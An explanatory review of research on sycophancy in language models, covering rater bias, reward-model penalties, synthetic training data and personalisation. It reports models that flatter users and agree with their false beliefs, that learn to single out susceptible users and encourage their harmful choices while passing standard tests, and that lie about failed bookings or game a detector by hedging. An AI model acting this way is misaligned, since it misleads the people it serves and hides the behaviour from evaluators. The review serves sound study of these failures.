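Suppose a rater compares two replies to someone who is sure that their gag-gift business will succeed. One reply agrees, and the other explains that the market is probably tiny. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe two reasons the rater might choose the first. The rater may doubt the plan but find the agreeable reply more supportive. Or the rater may share the person's belief and prefer the reply that matches it, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

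Raters may approve a sycophantic answer out of sympathy for the user or because they share the user's mistake, and the two problems need different remedies. Telling raters to put accuracy before kindness might restrain the sympathetic ones, but those who share the mistake would think they were already doing so.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first direct evidence that raters reward agreement, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness helped too, but the effects were small, with no single feature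 changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers chose between a persuasive reply that endorsed a misconception and a helpful one that corrected it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. None of them was the user who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up. So their mistakes more likely came from ignorance or persuasion than from a stake in being right.

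The models in that study are long out of date, and the researchers made the sycophantic replies unusually convincing by picking the best of 4,096 attempts. They also found that the model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so better raters would not remove every source of sycophancy.

### What later studies of raters found

Researchers at Meta returned to the question in October 2026 with a method that accounts for whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examines three sets of human choices. The figures below show how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

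| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers, choosing as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries, for a project on diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user deserved it. When the researchers counted only undue agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points for HH-RLHF, 2.0 for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment. This does not fit well with the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery. But optimisation can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency, and a model trained on many cases of deserved agreement may learn that agreement itself earns the reward.

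The gap in Community Alignment is small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of its pairs. Among the other pairs, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets.

That difference can't all be attributed to the raters, because the datasets also have different prompts, answers and instructions. Even within Community Alignment, American annotators favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims but disfavoured it by 14.2 points on contested claims about the users themselves. The researchers also examined only the annotators' choices, and did not train a model on each dataset to see which was more sycophantic.

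### Designing a rater pool

A developer can change who rates, what they know and when they decide.

| Choice | Bias it should reduce | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hired raters instead of users | A stake in one's own plan or opinion | Sympathy and common misconceptions |
| Experts instead of lay people | Mistakes that take training to notice | Disagreement among experts |
| Instructions to judge accuracy separately from support | Sympathy for the user | Errors the rater does not recognise |
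| Fact-checking before rating | Self-agreement on a mistaken belief | Questions with no checkable answer |
| Delayed rating | The immediate pleasure of hearing agreement | Good or bad luck in how things turned out |
| Written rules or model raters | The tastes of individual human raters | Bias in the rules or in the model |

The evidence for using experts' judgments is fairly good, at least in emotional support. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, showed people GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by users venting or seeking advice. Two clinically trained raters marked where a reply endorsed the user's reading of events or moral judgment, or intensified the emotion. Of the 30 instances on which both agreed, a majority of lay raters noticed only 18 (60%). Lay raters also found replies the model wrote as a friend about as helpful as those it wrote as a therapist, although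 in the wider study the friend's replies endorsed more and offered fewer alternative interpretations.

The lay raters were judging strangers' posts, so hiring raters who aren't the user would not have fixed this. Experts are imperfect judges too. The two clinically trained raters had an agreement score of only 0.40 on endorsement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Endorsement can also be appropriate, as when someone really has been treated unfairly. A sensible arrangement would have experts write the criteria and settle a sample of difficult cases, and have cheaper raters judge the rest.

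Models could be those cheaper raters. On endorsement, two models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters. But results depend heavily on the model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three models rank answers under Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy. The reward that best fitted Gemma's rankings still favoured sycophancy, while the reward for Qwen was roughly neutral and the one for GPT-OSS penalised it.

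Gaebler and colleagues could see this because they scored sycophancy separately, comparing an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. This is a useful check on human raters too, since a rater who sees only an agreeable answer cannot tell whether the model would have given the same answer to a user with the opposite view.

Written rules can also introduce the bias they are supposed to prevent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports an experiment in which a model wrote scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained under rules that emphasised 20 such values showed undue agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% under rules that emphasised the opposites. The researchers had picked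 these values because they expected them to cause problems, and randomly chosen values increased undue agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a developer should read the rules before training on them.

The case for fact-checking and delayed rating still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could not consult outside sources, but the study had no comparison group that could. With delayed rating, the gag-gift seller would judge the reply after three months of sales, when one that had sounded harsh might look better. But this would be slow, many users would never answer, and a good plan might have failed for reasons no adviser could foresee. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) has a quicker design for writing tasks, which measures users' approval separately from their revisions and the quality of the finished text. A developer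 could reward the improvement in the text even when the user disliked the feedback.

### Should the person who wrote the prompt rate the answer?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic rewards and models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, a setup they call author-coupled labelling. They reason that someone who writes a mistaken prompt shares the mistake by definition, whereas an independent rater may not.

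An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose raters choose the answer that matches their own belief 80% of the time, and 20% of people hold a certain misconception. An author who holds it will choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time. A randomly chosen independent rater will do so only 32% of the time, because most such raters know better:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

If 70% of people hold the misconception, the figure for independent raters rises to 62%, and separating authors from raters helps much less. A majority vote of five independent raters would lower the 32% to about 19% but raise the 62% to about 72%. When most people hold a misconception, adding raters of the same kind would make things worse, so a developer needs fact-checking or experts.

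Separating raters from users also leaves sympathy in place, since an independent rater can want to spare a stranger's feelings. But it may remove the enjoyment of praise, a motive distinct from self-agreement. Someone who writes a business plan has hopes and perhaps money invested in it, and may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant even while suspecting that it isn't.

Separating authors from raters resembles an auditor-independence rule that stops a firm from auditing books it kept itself, since both prevent people from judging their own work. But the auditing rule protects the report on one client from that client's auditor, while separating authors from raters changes the pooled choices used to train a model that will mostly serve people who contributed none of them. The change could reduce sycophancy even in an assistant with no memory and no returning users. It is therefore a training-signal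 measure and does not assume client capture.

There is some suggestive evidence. Chatbot Arena's raters are users of the site, and on invalid moral claims they favoured agreement far more than Community Alignment's annotators did. But with so many other differences between the datasets, that comparison cannot settle the matter. A proper test would keep the prompts and answers the same:

1. Ask people to write questions that reveal a belief with a checkable answer. Some beliefs should be right and others wrong.
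2. Write one agreeing and one disagreeing answer to each question, matched for length and warmth.
3. Have three people choose between them: the author, an independent rater who holds the same belief, and an independent rater who does not. Establish the raters' beliefs before they see the question.
4. Train one assistant on the authors' choices and another on the choices of randomly assigned independent raters, with everything else the same. Then compare how often each agrees unduly with new users.

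A gap between authors and independent raters who share their belief would suggest that a personal stake affects the authors' choices. A gap between independent raters who share the belief and those who don't would suggest that raters favor answers that match their own views. If raters who know that the user is wrong still choose the answer that agrees with the user, sympathy is a likely reason. With 2,000 choices from each group, the margin of error on these gaps would be about 3 percentage points.

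The last step matters because the conjecture is about the trained model as well as the reward. Authors might favour agreement more than other raters do without making the model more sycophantic, for instance if other parts of training cancel the effect. Until someone runs such a test, separating authors from raters is a reasonable precaution with an unknown benefit. It also has a drawback, because an author knows things about their own needs that a stranger has to guess.

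### User approval and the GPT-4o update

The thumbs-up data in OpenAI's April 2025 update came from users rating answers to their own messages. OpenAI said that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial when tested alone but together weakened the primary reward, and that the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI relied on users again when it decided whether to release the model. Its usual behaviour tests looked good, and the small number of users given the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests drew on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which favoured a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it before launch. The company gave more weight to the users' response than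 to the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

A developer who trains a model on user approval should have a different kind of judge decide whether to release it. OpenAI has since promised something close to this, saying it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

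It is still uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI also suspected that memory played a part. Testing a version trained with the thumbs reward and one trained without it, each with memory on and off, could separate the two causes. If the thumbs version flattered more even with memory off, the reward would have caused the difference. If the two versions differed only with memory on, the thumbs reward might have trained the model to make worse use of its stored information about each user.

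### When users' feedback teaches a model whom to flatter

The two explanations of sycophancy are most similar when a model learns from its own users, because the people who reward the answers also receive them. A model usually has no information about a hired rater, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. But a user's message and stored notes may reveal what would please that user.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice, the model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions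 and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

The model had learned a general rule about people who seem dependent or easily convinced. From outside, the result looks much like client capture, since the assistant gives in to some clients and not others. But the model would apply the same rule to a newcomer who seemed that way, so rotation would not help. A memory reset would help only if the signs of susceptibility were in the notes and not in the current message.

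Ordinary tests can miss such a model. If 2% of users were susceptible, and the model encouraged 90% of them and 1% of the rest, it would fail only about 2.8% of the time. When 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Testers therefore need to include users who sound lonely, trusting or dependent, and report the results for those users separately.

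Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data improved benchmark scores but otherwise did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking task, however, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings but led it to talk users out of booking at all.

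The users in these experiments were simulated, and their feedback was cruder than most people's. The results show that training can produce this kind of targeting, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in products. Training on approval may also produce habits other than flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions, which people tend to give as they leave a conversation. The models began saying "bye" more often, and the most heavily optimised one sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

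### A preference model for each user

Some researchers want to go further and give each user their own preference model. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling preferences serves an "average user" who represents no real person well. That complaint is fair for matters such as length, tone or the amount of technical detail, but much less convincing when someone asks whether a plan will lose money, because the answer doesn't depend on what they would like to hear.

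The client-capture diagnosis becomes much more plausible when each user has a separate preference model, because each person's approval then shapes the answers they receive and nobody else's approval balances it. Williams and colleagues expected the effects they found to get worse with user-specific models. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which proposes one way to personalise preference models, also warns that personalisation will amplify sycophancy.

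These are predictions, and the measurements so far concern other harms. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), preference models trained on individuals' choices got better at predicting those choices on two of three datasets, but substantially worse at reasoning and safety on the same two. The paper calls this a "personalization tax". The third dataset had little individual variation, and the results on it barely changed.

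One possible safeguard is to limit how far a user's preference model can move from everyone else's. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a model trained only on one person's feedback may amplify their extremes, and suggests regularisation across users, which pulls each person's model towards the others. In a simple version,

score = pooled score + w × (user's score − pooled score).

Suppose the pool prefers the frank reply about the gag gift by 0.5 points and the seller prefers the flattering one by 1.5. With w at 1, only the seller's taste counts and flattery wins by 1.5 points. With w at 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.1. Lowering w protects the user only if the pool's judgment is sound, since giving more weight to a pool that likes flattery would make the problem worse.

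Gârbacea proposes another safeguard, bounded personalisation, which keeps safety constraints the same for everyone and lets other preferences vary. To prevent sycophancy, those constraints would have to include accuracy and honest criticism as well as the usual bans on dangerous content. The seller could then train the assistant to be brief or funny, but could not train it to call the plan genius.

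A developer can check whether personal training has tied the assistant to its user by asking versions trained for several different people the same question, with no stored notes. If undue agreement varies between versions, each person's past approval is affecting the answers they get. Deleting a person's feedback and returning them to the shared version would then be a relationship measure that removes a real tie, which clearing the notes alone would leave in place.

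## Correcting the preference model

Some rater bias will remain whichever raters a developer chooses. A developer can also correct the scores that the preference model learned, without changing the ratings themselves. Shapira and colleagues worked out when those scores make a model agree more often with false claims, and how large a correction would prevent the increase. They proved that the correction works in an idealised version of RLHF but did not train a model with it, so the evidence that such penalties work in practice comes from other studies.

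### How training amplifies a small preference

In one test prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think it can. The reward gap is the preference model's average score for answers that agree with this mistake minus its average score for answers that correct it. A positive gap means that the model scores agreement higher on average.

How far a gap changes the model's behaviour depends on the strength of optimisation, which Shapira and colleagues write as β. A higher β means that training pushes harder towards high scores. (This β is the inverse of the one in the first section, where a higher β held the model closer to its base policy.)

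In an invented example, the base policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, answers that agree with the user score 1, answers that correct the user score 0.5, and β is 2. Training then changes the rate of agreement as follows.

1. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score). The multiplier is e², or 7.39, for an agreeing answer and e¹, or 2.72, for a correcting one.
2. Applied to the base policy's 30% and 70%, these multipliers give 2.22 and 1.90.
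3. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the new rate of agreement is 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%.

Raters who chose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time would produce a gap of this size. With a β of 5, the same gap would raise agreement to 84%.

Real answers differ in score even when they take the same side. Shapira and colleagues therefore average e^(β × score) over the agreeing answers that the base policy might write, and call the result m1. The same average over the correcting answers is m0. Agreement rises if m1 is larger than m0 and falls if it is smaller. So training amplifies agreement with a false claim when agreeing answers are over-represented among those the preference model scores highly.

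The effect of training also depends on the base policy. If it agreed only 1% of the time in the example, training would raise the rate to just 2.7%, so a model that almost always rejects the claim that muscle can turn into fat would still rarely agree with it.

When optimisation is weak, the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of the change. When it is strong, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, scores 3. Correcting answers score higher on average, and with a β of 0.5 training lowers agreement from 30% to 26%. With a β of 2, training raises agreement to 71%, which a developer who checked only the average scores would miss.

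### The smallest penalty that prevents the increase

The correction needs an agreement detector, written A, which is 1 if an answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it doesn't. The detector ignores who is right, so the developer must separately identify the prompts with a false premise. On those prompts,

corrected score = r − λA,

where r is the original score and λ is the size of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues show that the right size is

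λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m1/m0)).

In the first example, m1 is 7.39 and m0 is 2.72, so the logarithm of their ratio is 1 and λ is 0.5. The penalty lowers the agreeing answers from 1 to 0.5, level with the correcting ones, and agreement returns to 30%. If m1 is smaller than m0, training already reduces agreement, and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

The penalty produces the policy closest to what uncorrected training would have given, among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the base policy does. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

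A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false premise, but this controls only the average rate of agreement. For example, half of these prompts might be about health, with a reward gap of 1, and half about trivia, with a gap of −0.5. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time on both and β is 2, a single penalty of about 0.49 brings the average back to 30%, but the model would then agree with 54% of the false health claims and 6% of the false trivia. A developer should therefore separately check the subjects that matter most.

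Neither version of the formula has a term for what the user pays or how long they have used the assistant. Earlier conversation can still affect the scores, because Shapira and colleagues count it as part of the prompt, and a user's view may emerge over several messages. Stored notes could affect the scores in the same way. But a stranger who pasted in the same text would get the same scores, so the correction does not assume that the AI is captured by its client.

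### How often do preference models favour agreement?

To measure the reward gap, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all 128 with public preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, so training on these scores would usually make agreement less common.

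They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. This raises scores without training the model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, one to support the user and one to be accurate, so the preference models may have been responding partly to a warmer tone. One published example is a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue, which isn't really a false belief. The preference models were also small, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

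Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested stronger preference models, four of them near the top of a public leaderboard. They kept only questions on which the preference model gave the right answer its highest score when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion and counted how often the model favoured it:

| Preference model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
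|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model looks almost perfect when the user is right, probably because it so often sides with the user. A developer who switched from it to Skywork-Qwen-8B would cut undue agreement in the scores by 34 points on this test before applying any penalty.

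Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because asking "which answer is better?" reduces many considerations to one choice and leaves agreement with the user as an easy substitute for quality. Cheng proposes that training should instead penalise identifiable errors. The table gives some support to this argument, since even the best model favours about a quarter of the wrong suggestions, but the large differences between models suggest that better preference training can still help a good deal. The two approaches are compatible, because a penalty for agreeing with false claims is a penalty for an identifiable error.

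### Trials of a penalty

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried a penalty of this kind before Shapira and colleagues derived theirs. To detect sycophancy, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a preference model's internal activations, on about 400 labelled examples. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's sycophancy score from the preference model's usual score.

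In the test, users asked for comments on 300 poems and said that they liked or disliked each one. A sycophantic model gives warmer comments on the poems that the user likes. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers widened this gap when the answers were ranked by the ordinary scores from a preference model called UltraRM, but narrowed it when they were ranked by the penalised scores.

In a smaller trial with another preference model, Starling-RM, the ordinary scores already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. A developer should therefore measure the gap before assuming that a preference model needs correcting. Neither trial changed the model that wrote the comments, because best-of-N only selects among that model's answers.

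*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) later put penalties into reinforcement learning itself, using a reward with five parts. Several parts compared the model's answer to an insistent user with its answer without pressure. Another penalised hedging and agreement with the user's opinion. On a separate test in which users suggested wrong answers, sycophancy fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points in each of five small models, from 69–80% to 53–64%. The training had not used this kind of pressure, so the models had learned more than memorised phrasing, but more than half of their answers were still sycophantic.

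Removing the agreement penalty from one model's training raised its score for hedging and agreement from 0 to 0.287, while its other scores barely changed. So the penalty had an effect that the other four parts of the reward did not. But the full reward did not reduce moral sycophancy or the tendency to accept a flawed framing of a question. The second failure matters here because many false premises come from the way a user frames a question rather than from an open claim.

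The largest reported use is in a commercial product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

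Sycophancy fell by similar amounts for free and paying users, which fits a cause that both groups share. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and OpenAI did not report a version trained without the sycophancy score, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from that score. GPT-5 was also still sycophantic, and readily affirmed users' actions in Cheng and colleagues' study.

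### When the detector makes mistakes

Shapira and colleagues' proof assumes an accurate detector, but they acknowledge that a real one will have systematic errors, which the model may learn to exploit during training. An assistant could praise the gag gift's packaging, say nothing about the lack of customers, and leave the user as confident as before. If the detector classed that reply as neutral, the penalty would teach the model to flatter by omission.

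The poem trial hardly tested this, because choosing among 32 answers can pick out a reply that the probe fails to catch, but it doesn't teach the model to write more of them. Reinforcement learning can. Before Mohsin and colleagues added safeguards, training pushed their model towards short, hedging answers, which averaged fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. They fixed this by first fine-tuning the model on good answers and then keeping it closer to that starting point.

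In the final result, the model with the full reward scored zero for hedging and agreement with the user's opinion, even though the evidence supported that opinion on half of the test prompts. Either the model withheld warranted agreement or the detector missed it.

Deserved and undeserved agreement may be hard to separate inside a preference model. Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction in each model's activations that corresponded to agreeing with the user. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other drawback. The same technique worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for long answers. Papadatos and Freedman reported no such drawback, but they tested agreement with opinions of a poem, which have no right answer, so their test could not have revealed one.

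Artificial tests can make sycophancy look easier to remove from a preference model than it is. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a 2025 paper, reports successfully correcting a preference model after the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to some of its training answers. A bias toward a fixed phrase is much easier to remove than a bias toward answers that select facts in the user's favor.

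### Who knows which premises are false?

A penalty on all agreement would apply even when a model agrees with a user that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman ran into this problem when they trained a probe only on opinion questions, because the probe treated any agreement as sycophantic. They added questions with clear answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

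Doing this for ordinary conversations requires judging each claim. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* has separate labels for claims that are invalid, unsupported, contested, based on values or impossible to verify. It matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples, which is good enough to be useful. But false premises may be rare, in which case even a small error rate would penalize many true claims. If 100 of 1,000 claims were false and a grader misjudged 8% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones, it would flag 92 false claims and 72 true ones. Nearly half of the penalties would fall on prompts where the user was right.

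Some methods avoid labels. Mohsin and colleagues compared each answer with the one the model gave to the same evidence without pressure, so they could use questions of opinion. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaced the usual reward with a "Bayesian Truth Serum", a scoring rule first developed for surveys. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times, and each time predicts how the other answers will divide. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than these predictions suggested.

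For instance, if every prediction is an even split but 70% of the answers are "false", "false" scores log(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, and "true" scores log(0.3/0.5), or −0.51. A second part of the reward is for accurate predictions, and the method stopped reducing sycophancy when the researchers removed this part. With both parts, the share of answers that flipped under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method matched some approaches that train on known answers but needed considerably more computation.

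Both methods preserve the answer the model would have given without the user's influence, but that answer may be wrong. If a model's default answer is that muscle turns into fat, it will go on agreeing with users who believe this. A model that praises every business plan by default will also keep doing so. A developer still needs an outside standard for such cases.

### What the penalty leaves in place

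Even with a perfect detector and perfect labels, the formula only stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the first example, the corrected model still agrees with the false claim 30% of the time, because the base policy did. Sharma and colleagues found that the model they studied was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so this limit matters in practice.

The penalty also doesn't make agreeing replies milder, because it takes the same amount off each one and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the preference model scores an effusive endorsement above a cautious one, the corrected model will still favour the effusive one whenever it agrees. Reducing that would take a detector that measures how strongly an answer agrees, with a larger penalty for stronger agreement.

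A developer can push agreement below the base policy's level by raising λ. In the example, a penalty of about 1.2 instead of 0.5 would bring it down to 10%. But a larger penalty also makes the grader's mistakes do more harm. Suppose the user is right, the base policy agrees 90% of the time, and the scores are the same as before. Ordinary training would raise agreement to 96%. If the grader wrongly flagged the claim as false, the smaller penalty would leave agreement at 90%, while the larger one would cut it to about 70%.

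## Synthetic training data and activation steering

Synthetic anti-sycophancy data and activation steering can also reduce the sycophancy that a model had before RLHF, some of which may come from neither raters nor users.

### Sycophancy before any rating

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models when they had only learned to predict text and no rater had rewarded them for agreeing. The researchers used survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no agreed answer, and introduced each one with a user who held a particular view. The 62-billion-parameter model chose the user's view 19.8% more often than the 8-billion one, and the 540-billion model did so another 10% more often. When the researchers removed the user's opinion, the models showed no preference for the answers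 that would have matched it.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, raised the smallest model's rate by a further 26%. This stage used no preference model either. Wei and colleagues suspect that the examples did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinion from a user's instruction.

The survey questions came from a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Wei and colleagues report that this study found more sycophancy in larger Anthropic models and that RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse.

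Imitation of human writing is a plausible cause. People often talk to others who share their views, and they usually congratulate someone who proudly announces something, so a model that predicts text well should learn that agreement tends to follow an opinion. But none of these experiments traced sycophancy to particular texts. Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for the trend with size, and suggested only that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's view.

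If imitation causes sycophancy, relationship measures will not address the cause, because a model that has only read text has never had a client. Removing the raters' bias will not address it either. A developer can measure how much sycophancy each stage of training adds by running the stranger test after each one. Suppose a model agrees unduly with 20% of strangers after pretraining, 32% after fine-tuning on examples and 36% after RLHF. Neutral raters would have prevented only the last 4 points. Raters who marked down undue agreement could also reduce what the model had learned in the earlier stages.

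### Separating the opinion from the answer

To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues built synthetic training examples in which the user's opinion does not help predict the right answer.

1. They took a labelled item from one of 17 public datasets, such as the sentence "this movie is great" with the label "positive sentiment".
2. They turned it into a true claim or a false one.
3. They invented a user with a name, an age and a university post, who agreed or disagreed with the claim.
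4. They asked the model whether it agreed with the claim, and set the right answer by the dataset's label alone.

For one item, the four possible combinations are these:

| Claim | User's opinion | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |
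| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |

A model that always copies the user gets two of the four right, which is no better than guessing, and so does a model that always contradicts the user. Only a model that judges the claim gets all four right, so training strengthens that behavior. This depends on the invented users being right half the time. If they were right 80% of the time, copying them would be too, and training would reward the model for copying them whenever a claim was hard.

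The method also requires that the model can already distinguish true claims from false ones. Otherwise, the right answers will look random, and the model may learn to answer randomly whenever a user gives an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims without user opinions and discarded the claims it got wrong.

They then fine-tuned four models, using five parts synthetic data to one part ordinary instruction data. On the survey questions, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10% less often. In a separate test, users endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before fine-tuning, the models usually agreed with the user, although most rejected the same sums when no one endorsed them. Afterwards, the three larger models were almost always right, but the smallest began agreeing with every false sum, probably because it had been guessing on many of the training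 claims that passed the filter.

The training data contained no arithmetic, so the models learned something that carried over to a new subject. But the arithmetic test included no correct sums, so a model that rejected every sum would have scored perfectly. All the tests also used the same multiple-choice format as the training data.

Public datasets don't include labels for business plans. To make similar examples for the gag gift, a developer would need an independent assessment of the plan, and would then use the same assessment for a hopeful owner, a doubtful owner and one who gave no opinion. If that assessment were too favorable, the model would learn to overrate the plan equally for all three.

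### Newer models and automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour and see its scores before trying again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which humans submitted ideas, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

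For sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B, and 98% of their proposals built on Wei and colleagues' approach by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed, averaged over three benchmarks in a way that penalises a low score on any of them. They also repeated the search with some kinds of training forbidden:

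| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public datasets | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. In one version, the teacher receives a question without user pressure, and the model in training receives the same question with pressure added. The model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which carry more information than a single written answer.

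The table suggests that cleverly built examples help this model little unless the training method can use them well. But each row comes from a single search, and the best result from more than a hundred noisy trials will look somewhat better than it is.

Even the best method left most of the gap open, and its success varied by type of sycophancy. It closed 67.7% of the gap on feedback about users' work and 33.3% on personal disputes from Reddit. Given the overall score, it must have closed about 8% on questions where users suggest an answer. Of the three types, this is the most similar to the one Wei and colleagues' training data targets.

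### How far the training carries over

Chen and colleagues tested whether the improvements held outside the benchmarks the agents worked on. For each of the ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The unseen benchmark for sycophancy contained questions with false premises and users who kept pushing back. The chosen methods also usually helped in simulated conversations of up to five turns and on larger models.

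Other results in the same study show how easily this can fail. When agents trained a model against a single benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document), the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it did worse than the untrained model on a third. In another search, the researchers accepted only unusually original methods for sycophancy. The winner beat the ordinary search on the benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen it, but it was barely better than the untrained model in conversation.

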